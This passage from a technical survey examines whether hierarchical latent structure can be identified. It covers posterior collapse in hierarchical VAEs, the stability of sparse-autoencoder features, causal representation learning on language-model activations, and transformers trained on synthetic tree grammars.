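In other models, the restrictions on the networks break the tie, sometimes in favor of leaving the upper layer unused. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, derived the exact optimum for linear models with two latent layers. Suppose the decoder's noise has variance 1 at both levels, the encoder's noise in the lower layer has a fixed variance of 0.25, and the KL terms have their normal weights. At the optimum, the lower layer encodes any direction in which the data have a variance above 0.25, while the upper layer uses only directions with a variance above 4. For a direction with variance 1,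 the lower layer's codes have a total variance of 0.5. This is less than the noise variance of 1 that the model already assumes between the levels, so no variance is left for the upper layer to explain.

Collapse here is the model's best available solution rather than a failure of training. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find a similar threshold for complete collapse, which occurs when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the data's variance in every direction.

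Dang and colleagues also conjecture that when one layer of a chain collapses completely, all the layers above it become inactive. This must be true with an exact encoder, because the higher layers affect $x$ only through that layer.

### Measurements from 2016 to 2025

*Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues, 2016) reported the first detailed measurements, from models with up to five latent layers trained on MNIST. In the plain five-layer VAE, every layer above the second collapsed completely. The ladder model, which changes only the encoder, used all five. Its test score, the lower bound on the log-likelihood, was −85.23, compared with −87.49 for the best ordinary VAE. But most of this gain came from a tighter bound. More accurate estimates of the log-likelihood itself were −82.12 and −82.74, a difference of only 0.62 nats.

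Many later researchers credited top-down encoders like this one with solving the problem. In *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context*, Kuzina and Tomczak (2023) tested that claim on MNIST with four top-down models of similar size. They counted a latent unit as active if the variance of its average code across test images was above 0.01. The active counts and total KL below are calculated from their published percentages and averages. Lower test loss means a better fit.

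| Latent layers | Latent units | Active share | Active units | KL per unit | Total KL | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 490 | 38.3% | 188 | 0.047 | 23 | 79.6 |
| 6 | 735 | 37.9% | 279 | 0.031 | 23 | 78.8 |
| 8 | 980 | 33.5% | 328 | 0.022 | 22 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 1,225 | 33.6% | 412 | 0.018 | 22 | 77.9 |

About 60% of the units had almost zero KL, but the fit improved with every added layer. The share of active units fell partly because the total number of units grew, even though the number of active units more than doubled. The total KL hardly changed, so the deeper models spread about the same amount of information over more units.

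These shares do not show which layers are empty. To find out, Kuzina and Tomczak used a 29-layer model of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. They took the top few layers from the encoder, sampled the rest from the prior, and compared the result with the original image. The top five layers carried very little information about the image. Only 7.1% of the model's 105,000 latent units were active.

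More recent work still treats collapse as unsolved. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, report that deeper latent variables often become independent of the data. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues that each additional layer makes collapse more likely, because uncertainty about the latent values passes upwards.

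### Ways to keep the upper layers active

Sønderby and colleagues noticed that units which collapsed early in training, before learning anything useful, never recovered. Their remedy, "warm-up", starts training with reconstruction alone and gradually raises the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1. Together with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, warm-up activated additional layers even in ordinary VAEs.

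In a plain hierarchical VAE, the top layer receives information about the image only through the noisy samples of every layer below. The ladder encoder instead first passes upwards from the image without adding noise, then samples the layers from the top down. At each layer it averages an estimate from the image with the prediction from the layer above, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the estimate is 2 with variance 1 and the prediction is 0 with variance 0.25, the weights are 1 and 4 and the combined mean is 0.4.

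Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019) reported in *BIVA* that very deep ladder models still collapsed. Their model adds shortcuts to the decoder, so that each layer depends on all those above it, and gives the encoder random variables on both the upward and downward passes. They also trained it with free bits, which exempts a minimum amount of KL from the penalty, so not all the activity in its layers is due to the architecture.

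Child built still deeper models, with up to 78 latent layers, that no longer needed warm-up or free bits. But small design changes greatly affected how many layers carried information. In a 73-layer network, removing the residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, left the top 45 layers with no information. Enlarging the feature maps with a learned method left the top 13 with none, whereas enlarging them by copying neighbouring values left information in all the layers. The images were the same in each case, so the number of layers in use cannot depend on the data alone.

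Kuzina and Tomczak instead compute the top layer from the image with a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG compression, and keep only the low frequencies. This "context" cannot collapse because it is a fixed function of the image. Adding it to an otherwise identical architecture raised the share of active units from 34.4% to 41.9% on MNIST and from 7.1% to 10.8% on CIFAR-10. It also slightly improved the fit, but most units on both data sets remained inactive.

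### Abstract content or coarse detail

Active upper layers need not represent abstract concepts. In Child's model of 256-by-256-pixel faces, the first low-resolution layers contain under 1% of the latent variables but almost entirely determine the image's global features, while the other layers fill in local detail. *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality* (2022) similarly associates early layers with colour and shape, and later ones with texture.

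There is some evidence that upper layers encode more abstract content. In the five-layer ladder model, the codes of different digits form increasingly separate clusters towards the top. However, a 0 and a 1 also look different in a blurred thumbnail, so the clusters could reflect coarse shape rather than category. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) found that faces reconstructed from higher layers drift towards the most typical faces in the learned distribution. This could reflect an abstract representation of a face or just the loss of individual detail.

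The context experiment favours coarse detail, at least for fitting images. In it, a model whose top layer is by design a blurred version of the picture fits slightly better than one that learns its own top layer. The training objective may also discourage abstraction. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (2023) argues that most of the information in a natural image concerns barely perceptible detail, so a VAE can reduce its loss mainly by modelling that detail while neglecting what the picture shows. To address this, the paper trains the VAE on the codes of another autoencoder that has already removed the fine detail.

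The size of a layer also affects its content, so the designer partly decides what counts as top-level information. Williamson and colleagues divided 224 latent dimensions among three layers, each smaller than the one below by a fixed ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, the layers had 202, 20 and 2 dimensions, and images reconstructed from the top layer alone were uninformative. A ratio of 0.5 gives layers of 128, 64 and 32 dimensions, and the top layer then preserved recognisably more of the picture.

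### Why a good fit does not confirm the layers

A VAE can appear to learn a hierarchy even when its latent variables have none. Zhao and colleagues built an alternative VAE in which all the latent variables are independent, but some pass through more layers of the network than others. On MNIST, the variables with the shortest path controlled stroke width, those with the next shortest controlled the digit's width and tilt, and those with the longest mostly controlled which digit appeared. This order from simple to complex features comes from the depth of the network and cannot reflect causal arrows between the latent variables, because the model has none.

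Accurate reconstruction does not require several levels either. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) found that a one-level VAE with discrete codes could match the reconstruction accuracy of a hierarchical one once the researchers gave both models the same capacity and reduced the number of unused codes.

These results are consistent with the identifiability theorems, which apply only to models that meet their conditions and reproduce the data distribution exactly. A trained VAE usually does neither. Its objective is only a lower bound on the likelihood, so maximising it with a restricted encoder may not give the best-fitting distribution. The theorem for nonlinear hierarchies assumes that latent variables can be recovered exactly, which conflicts with the noise in the VAE's decoder. The chain also fails the graph conditions if each layer counts as one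 vector-valued variable, because each latent variable then has only one child and even that theorem requires two.

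## What counts as an observed variable inside a language model

In a questionnaire, the observed variables are the answers to the questions, but in a transformer, researchers must choose them. A transformer produces a vector at every layer and token position, with 768 coordinates in the small language model Pythia-160M, and researchers must decide which numbers, or groups of numbers, to treat as measurements. The table lists four options.

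| Observed variables | Theorems that could apply | Assumption under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates of the residual stream | Rank constraints for linear hierarchies | Some coordinates are pure children |
| SAE features | Discrete latent variables | The list of variables is fixed in advance |
| Whole vectors at several token positions | Known groups of variables, or time series | Each vector reflects only the latent variables at its own position |
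| Whole vectors at several layers | Two views of a shared latent variable | Each view has independent variation of its own |

### Single coordinates and the choice of basis

The coordinates of the residual stream are easy to record but largely arbitrary. Apart from details of normalisation, we could rotate every residual-stream vector, adjust the matrices that read from and write to the stream to compensate, and get a network with exactly the same outputs. A method that depends on the coordinates could find different concept graphs in the original and rotated networks.

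The earlier tetrad example, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ measure one latent variable and $X_3$ and $X_4$ another, shows how much a rotation can matter. Keep the loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the latent correlation of 0.5, but rotate the second and third variables by 45 degrees:

$$Y_2 = \frac{X_2 + X_3}{\sqrt2}, \qquad Y_3 = \frac{X_3 - X_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The covariances of $X_1$ with $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ are 0.732 and −0.286, and those of $X_4$ are 0.467 and 0.127. $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ are uncorrelated because $X_2$ and $X_3$ have equal variances. The three tetrad products change as follows.

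| Variables | $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$ | $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}$ | $\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.302 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Second and third rotated | 0.093 | −0.134 | 0 |

The difference between the last two products was zero and is now about −0.13. No other tetrad vanishes either, so the two clusters can no longer be found with the test. The rotation loses no information, since rotating back restores the original variables. But $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ each depend on both latent variables, so only $X_1$ and $X_4$ are still pure children.

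Training could in principle align coordinates with concepts. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks that predict a label through a softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. If the network has enough dimensions and training reaches the optimum, the part of the representation that affects the prediction is a linear mixture of the latent variables. To match single units to single latent variables, they also assume, among other things, exactly as many units as latent variables, non-negative activations, and a preference for small activations. Residual-stream coordinates can be negative, so the single-unit result does not apply to them.

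### Whole vectors at different token positions

Treating each vector as one unit avoids the choice of basis. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the vectors at two positions, and change the basis inside each with invertible matrices $R_A$ and $R_B$. The covariance block between them becomes

$$\operatorname{cov}(R_Ax_A,\ R_Bx_B) = R_A\,\Sigma_{A,B}\,R_B^\top.$$

Multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices does not change its rank, so the size of the bottleneck between the two vectors stays the same. In the tetrad example, the block with rows $X_1, X_2$ and columns $X_3, X_4$ has rank 1. It would still have rank 1 if we rotated $X_1$ with $X_2$, or $X_3$ with $X_4$. The rotation above changed the rank because it mixed a row variable with a column variable.

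Ranks between whole vectors show how many latent dimensions two positions share but do not separate those dimensions into concepts. Morioka and Hyvärinen (2023), in *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*, prove a stronger result for variables that come in known groups, such as readings from different sensors or observations at different times. In their model, each group $x^m$ is an invertible function of its own latent variables, $x^m = f^m(s^m)$, and latent variables in different groups influence one another pairwise. Each latent variable needs at least one neighbour in another group, and the pattern or strength of its connections must be distinctive. The form of the influences must also be asymmetric and sufficiently complex, which excludes linear Gaussian models. Under these conditions, each latent variable can be recovered individually,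 up to an invertible function.

Attention makes the first assumption hard to satisfy because it copies information between positions. If a text mentions Paris at position 3 and attention copies this to position 9, the vector at position 9 depends on a concept from position 3. We could count the copy as a separate latent variable at position 9, but the theorem requires a joint density, and a perfect copy has none with the original. The function $f^9$ also has to be the same in every text, which is plausible for sentences built from a template but less so for free text, where the ninth token can play any role. Finally, each latent variable belongs to a particular position, so finding a hierarchy would require a second analysis of the recovered variables.

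The time-series theorem of Li, Fu and colleagues includes several levels, but it requires past, present and future observations to be independent given the latent state. Attention can read from any earlier position, so that state would have to contain everything that later positions might read.

### Whole vectors at different layers

Layers are useful as observed variables because their order gives the direction of influence. However, the two-view theorem for nonlinear hierarchies is a poor fit when the views are an early layer and a later one. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the later vector is the earlier one plus whatever the layers in between added. Unless those layers erase something, the two views share the entire earlier vector, and a method that recovers the shared part would return that vector in an unknown basis, without separating any concepts.

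The first view should also have private variation that is independent of the second view. An early layer has little or none, because the network computes later layers from earlier ones without adding noise.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers often assume that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If so, theorems based on covariance rank fail for whole vectors. The covariance block between two 768-dimensional vectors has rank at most 768, so its rank cannot distinguish a bottleneck of 1,000 latent variables from no bottleneck. Theorems that assume invertibility also fail, because they need at least as many coordinates as latent variables.

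Recovery may still be possible if few concepts are active at once. Zhou and Klindt assume that at most $k$ latent variables are nonzero, and that every nonzero combination of at most $2k$ latent variables affects the measurement. Two different states then always give different measurements, because they differ in at most $2k$ latent variables.

For example, suppose three concepts point in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in a plane. The vector $(1,1)$ could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together. If only one concept can be active at a time, it must come from the third. If two can be active, the condition requires every four directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in a plane. The same condition allows at most 384 concepts to be active at once in 768 dimensions.

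The condition guarantees a unique answer when the directions are known, but learning them from data is harder. In simulations by Zhou and Klindt, unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true latent variables when one was active at a time, but did notably worse when more were active.

### SAE features as a list of variables

The features of a sparse autoencoder can serve as candidate concepts. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) learns an acyclic graph directly over such features, though its conclusion describes the graphs as only partial evidence.

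Features are rarely active, which makes negative dependence between them hard to detect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations. Features that reappeared in nearly every SAE were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and those that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18%. If two features are each active on 0.44% of tokens and never on the same token, their negative dependence is as strong as it can be at that rate, but the correlation between their on/off codes is only about −0.004. Detecting it takes roughly 200,000 tokens.

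Positive dependence is easier to detect, but rare activation also distorts the tetrads. If we threshold the four variables of the original one-cause example so that only 0.44% of cases count as active, the three products that should be equal differ by about 10%. With thresholds at the median, they differ by less than 3%.

Theorems for discrete variables avoid this distortion but have other requirements. The tensor-rank theorem needs observed variables with more states than the latent ones, so a feature coded as on or off has too few states even for a binary latent variable. Coding each feature as off, weak or strong would meet this requirement. However, the theorem also uses four-way tables, and four independent features of this frequency would be active together about four times in ten billion tokens.

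The training objective can also change the relations between concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that, for an idealised SAE with a penalty on total activation, no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when a particular other feature is active. For example, suppose "dog" adds the unit vector $u$ to the activations and "poodle" adds another unit vector $v$ at right angles to it, so that a poodle produces $u+v$. With separate features for "dog" and "poodle", the total activation for a poodle is 2. A single feature in the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ produces the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The penalty is therefore lower when the dictionary has one feature for poodles and one for other dogs.

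The dog feature and the poodle feature are never active together, even though every poodle is a dog. A causal search over the features would find a negative relation between the two concepts, even though the relation is positive in the network's own representation. Dorrell also shows that wider SAEs keep refining their categories, so the list of variables depends on dictionary size.

### Features that change between training runs

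Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or next-word prediction, so the stable features capture much of what matters to the network.

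However, a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. By that standard, $Y_2$ in the rotation example would count as the same variable as $X_2$. Features can therefore match across runs and still give different results in a tetrad test.

Unstable features did not reappear individually across runs, but the subspaces they spanned were similar. This resembles block-wise identifiability. A causal analysis could treat such a subspace as one vector-valued variable, as in the theorems for whole vectors.

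More training data makes SAE features more reproducible, but slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even with the smaller sample, reconstruction was close to that of the full-data SAE, so good reconstruction does not show that the features are reproducible. They also prove that features converge as data grow, but they assume that all optimal SAEs have the same features, which is the point in question.

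### Conditions for a nearly identifiable SAE

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which this assumption approximately holds. The paper defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data produce almost the same dictionary and almost the same feature activations for each input, up to the order and sign of the features.

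A stable dictionary is not enough to determine which features an input activates. Suppose the dictionary always contains four different directions in one plane, and an input may activate two features. If activations can be negative, any two of the directions can reproduce any vector in the plane. Two encoders could therefore share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different features for the same input.

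The theorem has four conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation vector $x$ to within a small error.
- The features active for either of two observed inputs are close to orthogonal. Formally, $(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$ for every vector of activations $z$ that uses only these features, where $D$ is the dictionary.
- Features occur in varied combinations. For any features $i$ and $j$, some pairs of inputs share $i$ and no other feature. In other pairs, one input activates $i$, the other activates $j$, and they share nothing.
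- When a given set of features is active, their strengths vary in enough ways to fill a region of positive volume.

The third condition rules out features that always occur together, as the knight and the horse would if the raid scene were left out. With the other quantities fixed, the differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original fourth condition was too weak and replaced it with the one given here.

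The theory was tested by making three successive changes to a standard SAE with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per input. The table shows what share of the features active in either of two runs are active in both. DINOv2 is a vision model.

| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.166 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
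| Penalty for features far from orthogonal | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.179 |
| Multi-step encoder | >0.99 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the last version reduced the reconstruction error to 0.001 and recovered almost the same activations every time, as the theorem predicts. On real activations, it had the lowest error but the least stable features. The best stability score for Pythia-160M, 0.63, means that two runs agree on about 31 of the 40 active features.

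Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability largely to optimisation. But their theorem covers any two SAEs that meet its conditions, regardless of how they were trained, so the instability suggests that real SAEs are too far from those conditions for the guarantee to be useful. They acknowledge that even a perfectly stable SAE might not recover the true concepts. Their theorem also does not cover causal relations between features.

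### Relations between concepts in a text

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, instead learn the concepts and their relations together. They take the whole vector $x_t$ at each token position as observed, and model it as

$$x_t = Az_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + Mz_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ describe the influence of concepts at earlier positions, and $M$ describes influences between concepts at the same position. The theory recovers the graph, and each concept up to order and scale, if the matrix $A$ is invertible and the concepts have a smooth density that is positive everywhere. The connections must also be sparse, in the sense that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. Adjacent concepts at the same position must have different parents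 at earlier positions.

On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the estimates had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true concepts. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, allowing influences from up to 20 positions back. To test it, they chose three kinds of text with obvious sequences, such as legal judgments in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". They picked the two concepts most active at those words and divided the coefficient between them by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For comparison, they fitted a regression to the features of an ordinary SAE.

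| Text | Song and colleagues | SAE with regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The chosen relations clearly stand out in the new model, but the score is biased towards that model. Its training penalises nonzero coefficients, which shrinks most of them and so reduces the standard deviation in the score's denominator. The description of the regression includes no such penalty. The test also shows only that the model finds a word order already visible in the text, not that one concept causes another inside the network.

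The real-data analysis also departs from the theorem. The main examples use 3,072 concepts for 768 coordinates, so $A$ has no inverse unless sparsity restricts the possible states. The researchers promoted sparsity with a filter that keeps only the strongest activations, but concepts that are usually exactly zero do not have the smooth, positive density that the theorem assumes. The model performed about as well as ordinary SAEs on standard SAE benchmarks, which suggests that its features are about as usable, but these benchmarks do not test the relations.

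### The parts of a story

Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, use differences between several data sets, called environments. They assume that every environment has the same causal graph and the same linear map from latent variables to observations, but that the strengths of the arrows vary. At most one noise term may be Gaussian, and there must be at least as many environments as latent variables. Under these conditions, one can identify the graph up to relabelling and recover each latent variable, possibly mixed with those of its parents that also affect all its children.

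The CREATOR algorithm looks for a weighted sum of the observations that is independent of what remains after regressing the observations on it. In a linear non-Gaussian model, such a sum must be a latent variable with no parents. The algorithm subtracts its effect and repeats the search, then uses ranks to remove unnecessary arrows.

For the language-model test, the researchers had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 short stories in each of three styles, which served as the environments: news, fairy tales and plain text. Each story had a background, a condition and an ending. The researchers ran the stories through six language models, took the last hidden states, and randomly projected them down to 30 numbers per story. The projection is harmless under their assumptions, because a linear map of a linear mixture is still a linear mixture.

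They judged success against a graph based on common sense, in which the background affects the condition and both affect the ending. They labeled the recovered variables by training a neural network to predict them from the models' hidden states for keywords about each part of the story. The table shows in how many of the six models each method found the expected arrow.

| Arrow | CREATOR | Earlier method (LiNGCReL) |
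|---|---|---|
| Background to condition | 4 | 2 |
| Condition to ending | 5 | 4 |
| Background to ending | 6 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

CREATOR did better than LiNGCReL, but the test is easy in one respect because the expected graph links every pair of variables, so it cannot show whether a method wrongly adds arrows. LiNGCReL did no better than a method that always links all three variables and labels them at random, which would find half the arrows on average and all three in one model out of six.

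The assumption that there are only three latent variables is also implausible. If three latent variables produced the hidden states exactly, as the model requires, the 30 projected numbers would have a covariance matrix of rank 3 within each style. Stories with different characters, places and wording almost certainly vary in more than three ways. Chen and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a broader evaluation.

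## Causes of the data versus features computed by a network

Researchers can use activations to study the causes that produced a text or the network's own computation. In the first case, activations serve as measurements of causes such as the text's topic or grammatical structure. The test on short stories had this aim, since the background, condition and ending belong to the story. In the second case, researchers want to know which features the network computes and which of these affect later features and the output. Steering a network by changing a feature requires this knowledge of its computation.

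A network with random weights shows how much the causes of the data can differ from the features a network computes. If the network turns every text into a different vector, its activations preserve everything in the text, including the evidence of its topic. Words such as "judge" and "verdict" appear together in texts about trials, so the activations for these words are dependent too, and a good method might recover the topic from them. But the untrained network does not use the topic for anything. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation will probably find features that explain the statistics of the activations, rather than features that the model's computations use.

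### Sentences from a known tree

Real text comes with no record of its causes, so some researchers train transformers on artificial sentences instead. The random hierarchy model generates a sentence as a tree, starting with a random hidden symbol at the root, replacing it with a group of symbols according to a rule, and repeating this at each level until it reaches the tokens. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's four constraints. The tree has the same shape for every sentence, each level has $v$ symbols, each symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, and no two symbols can produce the same group. Because of the last constraint, a complete sentence determines every hidden symbol.

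A small grammar with $v = 3$ and $m = 2$ produces sentences of four tokens.

| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Root | X → PQ or QR; Y → RP or QQ; Z → PR or RQ |
| Middle | P → ab or bc; Q → ca or bb; R → ac or cb |

For instance, Z can become RQ, and RQ can become "acca". Because the grammar is known, an algorithm called belief propagation can calculate the exact probability of any missing token. It first passes messages up the tree. The message $u(p)$ is the probability of the observed tokens below a node if its symbol is $p$:

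$$u(p) = \sum_{i,j} P(p \to ij)\,u_1(i)\,u_2(j),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the messages from its two children. Messages then pass down, carrying the evidence from the rest of the sentence. The message to the second child is

$$d_2(j) = \sum_{p,i} d(p)\,P(p \to ij)\,u_1(i).$$

The product of a node's two messages, rescaled to sum to 1, gives the probability of each symbol there. Suppose the first three tokens are "acc":

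1. Only R produces "ac", so the first middle symbol is R.
2. The third token, "c", can begin "ca" from Q or "cb" from R, so the upward message from the second middle symbol is 0 for P and ½ each for Q and R.
3. The root rules allow only P or Q after R, so the downward message is 1/12 each for P and Q and 0 for R.

Only Q is compatible with both messages, so the fourth token is "a". Without the first two tokens, the prediction would be 60% "a" and 40% "b".

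The pair "cb" would have led to the same prediction as "ac", because both come from R. A learner can use this to discover hidden symbols, by grouping pairs that have the same statistical relation to the rest of the sentence. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate how many sentences this takes. When each symbol produces a pair, finding the hidden symbols up to level $\ell$ above the tokens requires many more than

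$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1 - m/v}$$

examples. With $v = 24$ and $m = 6$, this is about 7,000 for the first level, 250,000 for the second and 9 million for the third. The losses of their trained transformers fell at the predicted rate. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, needed only about six times more data per level, compared with 36 times for transformers.

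Most theorems for discrete hierarchies assume that the children of a hidden symbol are independent given that symbol. They do not cover this model, even though its graph looks like a simple tree, because a rule chooses both children at once. Given R, for example, a first token "a" forces the second to be "c".

### Where the hidden symbols appear

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, used a similar model with four symbols, four levels and 16 tokens, but gave the rules unequal probabilities. They also added a filter that makes the symbols at a chosen level independent given the root and leaves the levels below unchanged, so strong correlations remain only within short blocks of tokens.

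Four-layer transformers trained to fill in a missing token predicted probabilities that closely matched those from belief propagation. In another task, the networks had to name the root symbol. Networks trained on filtered sentences and tested on unfiltered ones were exactly as accurate as belief propagation with the filtered grammar. That algorithm makes avoidable errors on unfiltered sentences, so the match is good evidence that the networks had learned the same function, though they may compute it by different steps.

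Attention patterns inside the networks give evidence about the steps, since attention combined tokens in larger blocks at later layers, in line with the tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained probes, small networks that predict a hidden symbol from activations. The probes accurately predicted a token's ancestors from each layer up to the corresponding level of the tree, and were less accurate for higher levels. Belief propagation normally goes up and then down the tree, which takes eight steps here, but the researchers showed that hand-set weights could produce the same result in four layers. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction for a wider class of grammars, with a number of layers proportional to the grammar's depth. These constructions prove that a transformer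 can parse in this way, but they don't show that trained transformers do.

A probe can succeed even when a network merely stores the tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues used a stricter test. They compared the effect of replacing a hidden symbol in a sentence with the effect of keeping the symbol but drawing a new rule for it, as when "ac" becomes "cb". Late in training, replacing a symbol changed the transformer's last-layer activations substantially, while drawing a new rule hardly changed them. The activations therefore encode the symbol and discard which tokens expressed it. Accurate prediction requires the output to behave this way, but the last layer has 512 dimensions for only 24 possible tokens and could have kept the discarded detail.

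Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) give the most detailed map in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. They trained a five-layer transformer on 32-token sentences from a five-level tree, which has 63 symbols including the tokens. They fitted each activation vector as a sum of contributions from all 63, so that variation explained by a hidden symbol's tokens is not attributed to the symbol itself. The table shows how much of the activation's variance each symbol accounts for when the network has just read the last token below it.

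| Layer | Tokens below the hidden symbol | Position | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 83% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8% |

The first three layers follow the tree closely, but the fourth does not. At position 16, the fourth layer mainly encodes the symbols for the last two groups of four tokens. The root accounts for no more than about 2% at any layer, which is less surprising because the network never receives the last token.

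Symbols also disappear when the network no longer needs them. In layer 3, the symbol for the first four tokens accounts for 99% of the variance at position 4, then 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three positions. Its share drops below 1% at position 8, where the symbol for the first eight tokens replaces it. The last layer mostly encodes predictions. At position 30, the hidden symbol for the next two tokens accounts for 51% of the variance, while the symbol for the two tokens just read accounts for 8%.

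These results come from one grammar and one training run. For most positions in layer 4, 30% to 50% of the variance does not fit any sum of separate symbols. A method that looks for one feature per hidden cause would miss that variance.

To connect the artificial sentences with real text, Cagnetta and Acevedo reasoned that if an abstract symbol stays encoded over many positions, activations at distant positions should resemble one another. They measured this resemblance in five pretrained language models and found that it increased with depth, as did the number of consecutive tokens for which a typical SAE feature stayed active. Removing one persistent feature reduced the resemblance by 3% to 13%, while removing a briefly active one reduced it by less than 1%. This fits a hierarchy in which abstract causes govern longer passages. But nobody knows the true causes of these texts, and a feature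 could also persist because it tracks something superficial, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks.

### Opposite directions, shared evidence

The hidden symbol R produces the tokens "a" and "c" in the data, but in the network those tokens produce the activation that encodes R, so the causal arrows are reversed. Changing R in the generating process changes the tokens, while changing the activation leaves them as they were and can affect only later computation. A correct causal graph of the text can therefore give wrong predictions about steering.

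The dependencies among the network's estimates can also differ from those among the causes. Suppose extraversion and neuroticism are independent with variance 1, and a single answer equals their sum plus noise of variance 1. If the answer is $x$, the best estimate of each trait is $x/3$. The two estimates are always equal, so a causal search over them would find one variable instead of two. If each trait also has one answer of its own with the same noise, the correlation between the estimates falls to 0.2, but it reaches zero only when the answers determine both traits exactly.

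The artificial sentences meet this last requirement, because the tokens below a hidden symbol determine which symbol it is. Once the network has read all of those tokens, a perfect estimate equals the true symbol. Ordinary language is often ambiguous, and a text seldom determines its author's intention or mood. In such cases the activations contain, at best, estimates of the causes. These estimates share evidence, so some of the dependence between them comes from the inference rather than from the causes.

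### Exact functions and broken faithfulness

Searching for the network's own structure poses a different problem because structural equation models include a noise term for every variable, whereas a transformer's input normally determines its activations. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, where $Y = f(X)$ exactly, to explain why this determinism violates faithfulness. $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, as the graph implies. But because $X$ determines $Y$, $Y$ and $Z$ are also independent given $X$, which the graph does not imply.

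The PC algorithm removes the link between any two variables that are independent given others, so it would delete both $X$–$Z$ and $Y$–$Z$. This would leave $Z$ unconnected even though it depends on both $X$ and $Y$. The same problem affects every layer of a network, because all activations are functions of the input, and any two of them are therefore trivially independent given the full input.

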